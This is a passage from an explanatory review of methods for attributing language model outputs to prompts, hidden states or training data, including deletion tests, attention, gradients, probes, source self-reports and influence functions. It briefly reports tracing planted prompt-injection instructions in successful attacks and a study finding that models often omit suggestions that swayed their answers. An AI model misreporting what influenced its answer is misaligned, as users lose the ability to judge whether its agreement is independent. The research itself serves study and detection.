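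They then tested whether removal scores could distinguish the two kinds of answer. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, leave-one-out put them in the right order 54 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5 7B, was right 50.7 percent of the time. That figure is imprecise (the range is about 41 to 61 percent) because only 35 of this model's answers came from memory.

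Abbas and colleagues think deletion does poorly because it removes support for every possible answer at once. Changing a date makes the passages conflict with the model's memory, so the answer has to follow one or the other. Deleting the date creates no such conflict, and the model can still answer from memory or from another passage.

Their labels also have a weakness, because a model might read a true date from a passage but reject an implausible false one, and the test would then wrongly count the original answer as memory. How often a model seems to use its memory depends partly on how believable the edit is. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers labeled as memory was 4.6 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off.

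The experiment also shows that a model may not rely on its memory even when it can produce a fact from it. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier trained on a model's internal activity and attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the context when either the context or the model's memory was enough to answer. So when a removal score is low because the model could have answered without the user's text, the model may still have taken the answer from that text.

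### Information the model could not have known

Removal works much better when the weights cannot supply the information. Xiao and colleagues gave models long lists of randomly generated keys and values, which no model could have learned in training, and asked for the value for one key. TokenShapley identified the right entry in all 500 examples, and so did ContextCite with 64 random deletions per example. With only 8 deletions, ContextCite's accuracy was 81 to 83 percent. The task is easy, and Xiao and colleagues note that an exact text search would also solve it.

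Liaw and colleagues used fictional news items as the passages in their experiment. One described a coating that turned blue when heated, and the model had to name the color. Deleting that item lowered the probability of the answer far more than deleting any other.

Planted instructions are another good case, because the model would not have followed them if they had not been in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined 91 successful attacks of one kind on Llama 3 8B, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can trace Google's notorious search answer recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza back to a joke on Reddit.

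Private documents, unpublished drafts and events after a model's training are similar. So are the three sentences about the leeks, unless the woman has published them somewhere that training data might include.

Running the request without the document tests whether the model can produce the information unaided. If it cannot, a large drop after deleting a passage is good evidence that the passage supplied the information. Among the 205 values that Qwen2.5 7B could not produce unaided, Abbas and colleagues classified only 2.9 percent as coming from memory, compared with 13.2 percent of the values that it could produce. The check is not perfect, possibly because a model can fail to recall a fact from the question alone but recall it when given a related passage.

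Even with private information, a high score for the user's input can leave the model's part of a line uncredited, as in the translation example. If the model writes that the father had soil under his fingernails, deleting the woman's sentence about his thirty years of growing leeks would make that line much less likely. Her sentence would get credit for a detail she never gave.

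## Attention and gradient scores

Testing the effect of deleting parts of a prompt takes many extra runs of the model. Attention weights and gradients are quicker to obtain because they come from the model's own computations, and both can score every word of the prompt.

### How attention combines tokens

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer updates. Attention is the step that brings information from one token's vector into another's.

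For each token, the model computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. In simplified form, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write this as

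αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

updateᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and αᵢⱼ is the weight of token j in the update of token i. A model that writes text can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this computation side by side with different queries, keys and values. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads.

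Suppose the model has written "one green blade in the" and is about to write "gravel". The table shows invented figures for one attention head at that point.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the prompt | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "gravel" in the woman's summary | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| A comma | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

### Why a large weight can mislead

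The start marker has by far the largest weight, but "gravel" contributes more than seven times as much to the update because its value vector is longer. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an older Google model that analyzes text but does not write it. Separator tokens, periods and commas had large weights and short value vectors, so they contributed little.

Some positions receive high attention regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot give every token a weight near zero, even when none is useful. Much of the weight then goes to the first token, usually a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt goes to the first token. In one head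 they examined in Gemma 7B, the marker also had the shortest value vector, so attending to it barely changed the head's output.

Layers also mix information from different tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that after BERT's first layer, the original token typically accounted for less than a third of the vector at its own position. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor in 30 percent of cases. A late layer's attention weight on "gravel" therefore applies to a vector that also contains information from other words.

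The vector at each word's position also contains some of the model's own knowledge, because each layer adds information from the weights. By a late layer, the vector at the user's word "leek" may reflect that leeks are green. If an attention head draws on that vector when the model writes "green", a chart of the head's attention will highlight "leek", even though the user never mentioned the color.

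*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) partly corrects for mixing between tokens. One of its methods, attention rollout, combines the weights from successive layers to trace a vector back to the original tokens. Its scores agree better with gradients and deletion tests than raw attention does. But rollout uses only attention weights, so it cannot separate what the model's own knowledge added.

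### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. These older models read text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

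Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradient scores, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the original weights heavily emphasized the word "waste". The researchers constructed different weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the weights also barely changed it.

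In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the test with substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention with parts that were trained together, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without training a model that would produce them. It is also easy to find many sets of weights that give the same answer when the model makes a single yes-or-no prediction from a long review. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

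Their experiments supported this. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight worked almost as well as learned attention, so those datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention mattered. On others, they fed the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, that model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.75 with the learned weights and 0.40 with equal ones. It was 0.50 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently carried information about which words were useful.

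*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) took a third position, questioning why anyone would use attention to measure how important each word was when other methods exist for that purpose. All sides were arguing about which input words mattered to a prediction. Even a perfect answer would not show how much of the output came from the model's weights.

### Learning which heads to use

Attention may still be useful if some heads are more informative than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example in which a model names a football player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three field goal distances in the article, while others attended to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

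score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to a piece of text s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. The sum covers every head in every layer. To find the coefficients, AT2 deletes random parts of many prompts, measures how the probability of each response changes, and chooses the values of θ that best predict those changes.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response, so AT2 takes less total compute after about 2,000 responses. The coefficients are specific to one model, so each new model requires its own training.

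In tests on three open models, AT2 matched ContextCite using many deletions, on both the drop in log-probability and the LDS. It consistently beat both a simple average over all heads and a gradient score. It did about as well when trained on examples from a general collection as on examples from the task at hand. Removing the passages that AT2 scored lowest also improved answers to questions that required combining two documents.

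AT2 has the same limits as deletion tests because it is trained to predict their results. Suppose an attention head copies "leek" from the woman's summary, but the model could have written the word without the summary. AT2 could give her text a high score, which would describe what happened more accurately than a low score. But its training and evaluation would both count the high score as an error, because deleting the summary changes little.

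AT2 also cannot divide credit between the prompt and the model. It is trained to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual effects within each example, and that correlation stays the same if every score in the example is multiplied by ten. The scores can therefore rank the pieces of a prompt, but their total does not measure how much the prompt contributed overall.

### Tracing context to particular heads and layers

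In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to supplied documents in retrieval-augmented generation, where software finds relevant documents and adds them to the context. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does, but compares the whole next-token distribution before and after each deletion, not just the probability of the token the model wrote.

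The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no tokens in common. A sentence's score is the sum of these values over the tokens of the response.

On questions that require several pieces of evidence, ARC-JSD was up to three times faster than the other methods and on average about 10.7 percent more accurate at finding the sentence that the dataset lists as evidence for the answer. This measure of accuracy is corroborative, although the method is contributive, and a model that answered from memory may not have used the listed sentence.

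Li and colleagues then removed the top-scoring sentence and measured how much the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer changed. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately and store much of what a model knows. The heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, and the feed-forward layers that changed most were in the middle and higher ones. Wu and colleagues had earlier found "retrieval heads" in similar places by hiding an unrelated sentence in a long text and identifying the heads that copied it.

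Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads changed responses more than disabling ten random ones, with an average divergence of 2.23 compared with 1.53. But the results for random heads varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.76. In another test, Li and colleagues weakened five of the highest-scoring heads and feed-forward layers whenever these were pushing the response away from the right answer. This reduced the share of responses that contradicted a correct answer in the context from 13.4 to 8.2 percent, while weakening random parts reduced it to 12.7 percent.

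These results suggest that some components matter more than others for using context, but they do not justify crediting the user with whatever passes through attention heads and the model with whatever comes from feed-forward layers. In one example, the model was given context stating that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and it answered that a mosquito has two. The probability of "two" rose sharply after a late feed-forward layer. That layer may have converted "a pair" into "two", recalled the fact from training, or done both.

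Li and colleagues interpret very low scores for every sentence as a sign that the model answered from memory or that the documents were irrelevant. They suggest flagging an answer when all the scores are below 0.02 bits. Repeated information can also make every score low. In the "leek" example from the previous section, deleting just one of the two sentences about the leeks lowers the word's probability from 0.90 to 0.80, a divergence of only 0.014 bits if the other words keep their relative probabilities. Deleting both gives a divergence of 0.72 bits. The rule would flag "leek" as unsupported by her text, even though the model would almost never have written the word without those two sentences.

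### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Words do not change by small amounts, but their vectors can. Let f(x) be the log-probability of the response when the prompt's tokens have vectors x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest score, gradient times input, is

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the actual prompt, so it can miss the effect of repeated information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly each leek sentence is present, and the model's support for "leek" is x₁ + x₂, up to a maximum of 1. When both sentences are fully present, a small change to either one leaves the support at its maximum, so both get a score of zero.

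Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a blank prompt, and moving gradually to the real one. It adds up the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the leek example, support rises during the first half of the path and is flat during the second, so each sentence gets a score of 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in f between the real input and the baseline.

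### How the baseline sets the user's share

This property seems to offer a clean split between user and model, because

f(input) = f(baseline) + the sum of the prompt's scores

We could treat the baseline term as what the model does on its own and the rest as what the user's prompt added, but the split depends on which baseline we choose. For example, a stanza might have a log-probability of −1 with the woman's prompt, −9 with an empty prompt and −3 with a generic prompt such as "Write a poem about a father's garden".

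| Baseline | f(input) | f(baseline) | Prompt's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | −1 | −9 | 8 |
| Generic prompt | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The prompt's part is four times larger with the empty baseline, although the model, prompt and stanza are the same. Both figures are correct. The 8 comes from comparing her prompt with no prompt, and the 2 comes from comparing it with a request that almost anyone could have made.

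Xie and colleagues' proposed measure for a whole prompt also requires choosing a baseline. Their ratio is 8/9, or 0.89, with the empty baseline. With the generic prompt instead, it would be 2/3, or 0.67.

As with leave-one-out, the same weights produce both terms, so no choice of baseline prompt isolates the model's knowledge.

### The impossibility results

Even with an agreed baseline, individual scores can be misleading. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at the basic task of telling how a model responds to changes in one feature of its input.

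Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to f(input) − f(baseline), or to f(input) minus the average of f over several baselines. With a linear method, if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

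The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline reaches outside the range of changes that we want to know about.
2. The possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

An example with a single feature shows why the result holds. If f(input) is −1 and f(baseline) is −3, completeness requires a score of 2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the current input. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and conclude that for any rule based only on the scores, the worst-case rate of false alarms is at least as high as the worst-case rate of correct detections.

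Attribution methods might work better on models used in practice than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The remedy they could prove works is to change the input and rerun the model many times, which took about 20,000 runs in one example with ten features.

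The theorem applies to the usual reading of a word's score, that a high value means the output is sensitive to that word and zero means it is not. It does not directly cover a sentence that is either present or absent, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values. It also does not affect the total, so the prompt in the example still raised the log-probability by 8 compared with an empty prompt.

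Later work has mostly refined this result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. The paper proves that gradients are uninformative if all we know about a model is that its output changes smoothly. They become informative when we know limits on how steep and how curved the model's function is. The proofs concern tabular data, and useful limits would be hard to establish for a large language model.

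*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead questions the requirements, calling completeness "overly restrictive" and keeping only linearity. Dropping completeness would also remove the sum that made a split between prompt and model look possible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features can help. This is a reason to score the prompt's two leek sentences together.

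### Tests on text

Gradient scores can also reflect biases of the method and the model. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, to classify random strings of words or punctuation with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position or word should have mattered more than another. All six scoring methods they tried still showed consistent biases. With ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favored the beginning of the text, while integrated gradients scored periods higher than commas.

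Those models only classify text. On models that generate text, the AT2 paper compared its method with a score based on gradient size, which did consistently worse despite taking more computation. Li and colleagues compared ARC-JSD with MIRAGE, a gradient method designed for retrieved documents, and found MIRAGE less accurate on the questions that required several pieces of evidence.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what their models already knew, but neither of these comparisons did, so neither shows whether gradient scores can distinguish between facts the model took from the prompt and facts it learned in training.

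## Reading hidden states and asking the model for its source

A model's internal activity differs depending on whether it copies a name from a document or recalls one from training. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect the difference. Another method is to ask the model where its answer came from.

### How a linear probe works

The vectors that a model computes for each token, layer by layer, are its hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

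p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from answers whose source they know. Without changing the language model, they adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for answers from memory and close to 0 for answers from the context.

A linear probe is too simple to work out much on its own, so if it succeeds, the hidden states probably already contained the information. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

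### Names that only one source could supply

For *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer built examples in which only one source could supply the answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names, such as Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham. They then tested whether a model could produce each name without the passage, using three differently worded prompts, and counted the name as known if the model succeeded on any of them.

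Each passage ended with a cue like "The king is called", which the model completed with a name. If the model knew the name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, the name stayed in the passage and the model had to read it there. The resulting collection, AttriWiki, has 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

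The best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to both kinds of answer and has a maximum of 1. Probes that used only the last layer scored 0.84 to 0.90, and those that combined all the layers scored higher. Classifiers that saw only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.67, probably because passages about little-known names have a somewhat different vocabulary.

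Without further training, the probe was also 92 to 99 percent accurate on two outside question sets. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only the questions that the model could not answer without it. WebQuestions has no passages. A classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would get both sets right, so these figures are less impressive than they look. To rule this out, the researchers paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still labeled 92 percent of the answers as coming from memory.

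It is harder to rule out that a text search would work as well. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the name when the correct label is "context" and lacks it when the label is "memory", so searching the prompt for the model's answer would separate the two labels almost perfectly. The text-only classifiers could not run this search because they saw the passages without the model's answers.

Brink and colleagues tested a related shortcut by adding unrelated paragraphs that contained the right answer. A text search would credit the context every time. On Llama, the linear probe was right in 72.4 percent of cases, while a more complex probe with a small neural network was right in only 54.1 percent. The linear probe therefore detects more than whether the answer appears in the context, although the answer's presence does affect it. Some of its apparent errors could be correct, if the model did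 take the answer from the unrelated paragraph.

### Why probes score higher than removal tests

The removal methods that Trinh and colleagues tested on cybersecurity questions scored barely better than guessing and far below the AttriWiki scores. The results are compatible because the tasks are very different.

In AttriWiki, one source is always missing, but in the cybersecurity test the model could answer every question from its weights and was also given relevant passages. When both sources were sufficient, the probe attributed most answers to the context. The experiment had no independent way to establish where those answers came from, so we don't know how accurate the probe is in that situation. A probe that had learned only to detect whether the passage contained the answer would also tend to attribute answers to the context.

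The probe also labels a single name, whereas Trinh and colleagues needed a label for each of six passages. It might show that "Henry III" came from the context, but not which sentence supplied it. Trinh and colleagues criticize AttriWiki on similar grounds, though they did not run its probe on their dataset.

Prompts that contradict what a model knows, like the altered dates that Abbas and colleagues used, allow a closer comparison between the AttriWiki probe and leave-one-out scores. On such prompts, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, whereas leave-one-out scores did only somewhat better than guessing. The questions and measures differ, but these results suggest that hidden states contain information about the source that leave-one-out scores don't capture.

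The probe's performance varied with the subject. For Mistral, it fell to 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

Probes take little compute to run once trained, but each language model needs its own. They also require hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025) uses attention heads to trace the sources of a model's knowledge, but this requires internal access too.

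A poem is a poor fit for this kind of probe. Brink and colleagues say their method struggles with text that has no clear name to label. In "Plot 14", a line about soil under the father's fingernails would draw on both the woman's story and the model's knowledge of gardening. The probe would return a single probability for context versus memory, and a value near 0.5 could mean either that both contributed or that the probe's prediction was uncertain.

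### Asking the model

A user who cannot see hidden states can still ask the model where its answer came from. The reply is a source report.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested the simplest kind of report, a model's account of who chose a word. They either gave a model a pair of words to repeat or gave it the first word and had it choose the second. Then they asked the model whether it had been given the second word or had generated it. The six models were older open ones from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families.

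When asked immediately, the models recognized their own words every time. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly attributed 66 percent of the supplied words but only 48 percent of their own. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed just 38 percent of their own words and credited the user with the rest.

### What a source report depends on

When asked for the source of an answer, a model might reread the document, judge whether the answer is something it knows, or draw on information left over from when it answered. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

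They began with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals and authors, and kept those that each model could recall. The four models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then reported its source as "context" or "knowledge". For the capital of France, the expected results were:

| Document | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
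| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The instructions told the models to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted what they had learned in training, so the second answer is "Tokyo".

The experiment used the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values (vectors used in attention) for each token the model reads or writes, so that later tokens can draw on them. The cached vectors for a question depend on the document before it, so the same words can have different cached states. Afendulev and colleagues changed parts of the cache after the model had answered but before asking it about the source.

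They first deleted the document or replaced it with a different one. None of the reports changed, even though the models could quote the replacement. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" as its source when the replacement document was about Canada.

Next, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different reports. They copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run into the other without changing the document. The report changed to match the copied state in every eligible case on all four models. Copying the state from a run with the same report changed nothing.

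On the two smaller models, they also altered the cached values directly:

V′ = V ± αd

Here V is a cached value vector, and d is the average difference between its values in runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. α sets the size of the change. Adding d pushes the report toward "context", and subtracting it pushes toward "knowledge". At α = 3, these changes reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, compared with at most 1.1 percent for random changes of the same size. The directions also worked on kinds of facts not used to calculate them.

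A change three times the average difference is larger than the usual gap between the two kinds of run. At α = 1, most reports stayed the same. But Afendulev and colleagues also copied only the part of the cached state that lay along such directions, for both keys and values, without enlarging it, and this changed 97.9 percent of reports on one model and 100 percent on the other.

### What the trace might record

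In this setting, the model's report of its source depends on a trace of the earlier computation. Replacing the document had no effect, so the model can't be producing the report by rereading the document. Copying the cached state changed the report while the answer stayed the same, so judging the answer can't fully explain the report either.

However, the trace may show only that the document contained the answer, not which source the model used. The models already knew that Paris is the capital of France, so they could have answered from memory even when the document stated it. Afendulev and colleagues treated "context" as the expected report in that case without establishing where the answer had come from, and they leave open which of the two the trace records.

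Applying the same change while the model was answering switched 51 to 85 percent of answers to the other source, against the model's instructions. With the Tokyo document, for example, the model might answer "Paris" despite being told to follow the document. This is evidence that the altered state affects which source the model uses, but changing a signal that a relevant document is available could have the same effect.

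The experiment also wasn't designed to measure how accurate source reports are. It included only runs that gave the expected answer and report. Usually 92 to 100 percent of runs did, but these were short conversations about a single fact, with one wording of the source question. The document edits and cache transplants gave nearly the same results with Wikipedia paragraphs, which strengthens the account of the mechanism but doesn't settle how accurate the reports are.

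If reports depend on cached state, it matters when and where someone asks. Suppose the woman pastes the finished poem into a new conversation and asks the model whether "leek" was her idea. The new cache contains nothing from the run that produced the poem, so the model can only guess from the text.

### Checking statements against the model's behavior

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that each came with a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, such as a user saying "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its response by naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers compared these statements with how the models answered when the information was missing.

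The researchers then removed the information and had the model answer four more times. They classified the information as follows:

- It was influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the information present, but at most once in four attempts without it.
- It was non-influential if the model gave a different answer with the information present, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it.
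- The remaining cases did not count.

Their main measure, balanced accuracy, averages how often a model names influential information and how often it omits non-influential information. Always answering "none" scores 0.50, as does random guessing.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions that included user suggestions. Most tended not to name the suggestions that had changed their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named them 10 percent of the time, and GPT-6.1-sol 17 percent. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answers, but also 65 percent of those that had made no difference.

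These omissions affect a fairly small share of answers, because the models rarely changed their answers to match a wrong suggestion. Depending on the model, wrong suggestions influenced the answer in 0.6 to 5.9 percent of cases on trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent on questions about common misconceptions.

### When the user confirms what the model knows

Zhou and colleagues count information as having no influence if it confirms an answer the model already had. If a user correctly suggests "Paris" and the model would have said "Paris" anyway, the correct statement of the user's influence is "none". This is useful to someone who wants to know whether the model's agreement independently supports their view.

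The two studies can differ on which report is right, so a model could fail one test by giving the report that passes the other. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, Afendulev and colleagues expect the model to report "context". Zhou and colleagues would count the document as having no influence, because the model would give the same answer without it.

Like leave-one-out scoring, the definition can miss a fact the user supplies twice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, and that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change.

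### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT. They had a model answer questions with supplied information, then tested whether removing the information changed the answer. They kept the model's reasoning and answer but rewrote its final statement to match the test result, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses.

Training raised four open models' balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50 after training on the same statements in shuffled order, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. When trained to acknowledge influence in its hidden reasoning, the model scored 0.74 in that reasoning but still 0.50 in the answer the user sees.

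Some of the improvement could come from a simple rule of naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. This rule alone scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. When only answers that match the suggestion are counted, the rule always scores 0.50, while three trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82 across three question sets. These scores are a better estimate of how well the models distinguish influence from agreement.

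Training covered four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on three of these and on three kinds not included in training.

| Kind of information | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
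| A "verified answer" tag before the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| A user's claim to be an expert | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| A note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The training carried over to two of the three unseen kinds, though the gains shrank when the researchers reworded the information. The gain for the tag fell from 0.24 to 0.04. Results for system prompts barely improved, which matters in commercial products, where a developer's hidden instructions may shape an answer that the user believes is the model's own.

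Training on a single kind of information could lower scores on other kinds. After training on user suggestions alone, the model's score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. The trained models also scored only 0.75 to 0.79 on prompts that contained two conflicting pieces of information.

Even after this training, a model might make a correct statement by guessing well which questions are hard enough for a suggestion to matter, rather than through any special access to its own workings. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect, though the trained models did better than a baseline that simply asked the untrained model whether it knew the answer.

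*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models predicted their own behavior, the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a given model's behavior better than its own prediction did. The questions concerned behavior in general, not the source of a particular answer, but the result is a reason for caution about models' self-knowledge because it shows that a plausible self-description can rest on knowledge that many models share.

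Zhou and colleagues warn that a user could mistake "none" for proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. For high-stakes uses, they recommend checking such statements by rerunning the model without each piece of supplied information.

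## Influence functions and the model's training data

When a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the words come from its training, but tests on the prompt cannot show which documents they came from. Training data attribution looks for those documents by scoring how much each training example contributed to an output. Many of its methods derive from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model would differ if one example had been left out of its training data.

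Because the prompt stays fixed, an influence function compares training examples only with one another, not with the user's text. The resulting ranking can help explain the model's contribution to an output, but it doesn't measure the user's contribution.

### From retraining to a formula

The most direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how the surprisal of the output changes, which researchers call the loss in this setting. If the loss rises, the example had supported the output. Testing n examples this way requires retraining the model n times, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

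Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the shortcut as follows:

1. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over all the examples. At the minimum, the examples' gradients cancel out.
2. Suppose one example z counts slightly more or less in that average. The minimum then moves a little.
3. The distance it moves depends on the example's gradient, which measures how hard the example pulls on each weight, and on the curvature of the average loss, which measures how firmly the other examples hold the weights in place. A matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the curvature.
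4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the output's loss gives the change in that loss.

Removing z reduces its part in the average by 1/n, so

change in loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the query (the prompt together with the output), and ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the output's loss and the training example's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it can be left out when ranking them.

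To see why the curvature matters, suppose a model has only two weights, with invented figures throughout. Nearly every training text affects the first weight, which handles commas, but few affect the second, which handles leeks. The curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and a line of "Plot 14" has the gradient (3, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
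|---|---|---|---|
| An essay full of commas | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.12 |
| A gardening column about leeks | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The model learns about commas from so many other texts that removing the essay would hardly matter. Dividing by the curvature accounts for this. Without that step, the essay ranks first.

### Why the scores don't add up to the model's share

The scores of all the training examples add up to zero, so their total can't measure the model's contribution. This is because the examples' gradients cancel at the minimum of the training loss, and each score multiplies one of those gradients by the same two terms. The total is zero for every output, whether the model recited a speech from memory or translated a private note that only the user had.

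Real training stops short of an exact minimum, but the sum is still small. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues found in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) that the scores for each output averaged close to zero in their experiments. Summing only the positive scores would give a larger number, but the method produces no comparable number for the prompt.

The user's text can still affect the ranking, because the gradient of the output's loss depends on the prompt. If the woman asks for a poem about leeks, a gardening column may rank high because she chose the subject. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring against a single example favors training texts that resemble it on the surface. They instead measure influence on a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a concept, such as "evil".

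In one test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Their method reduced the model's "evil" score more than ordinary influence functions did. The method is useful for finding the source of a general tendency, but it ranks only training examples.

### Approximating the curvature

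Even a small language model may have 100 million weights, and its Hessian would have 10 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations:

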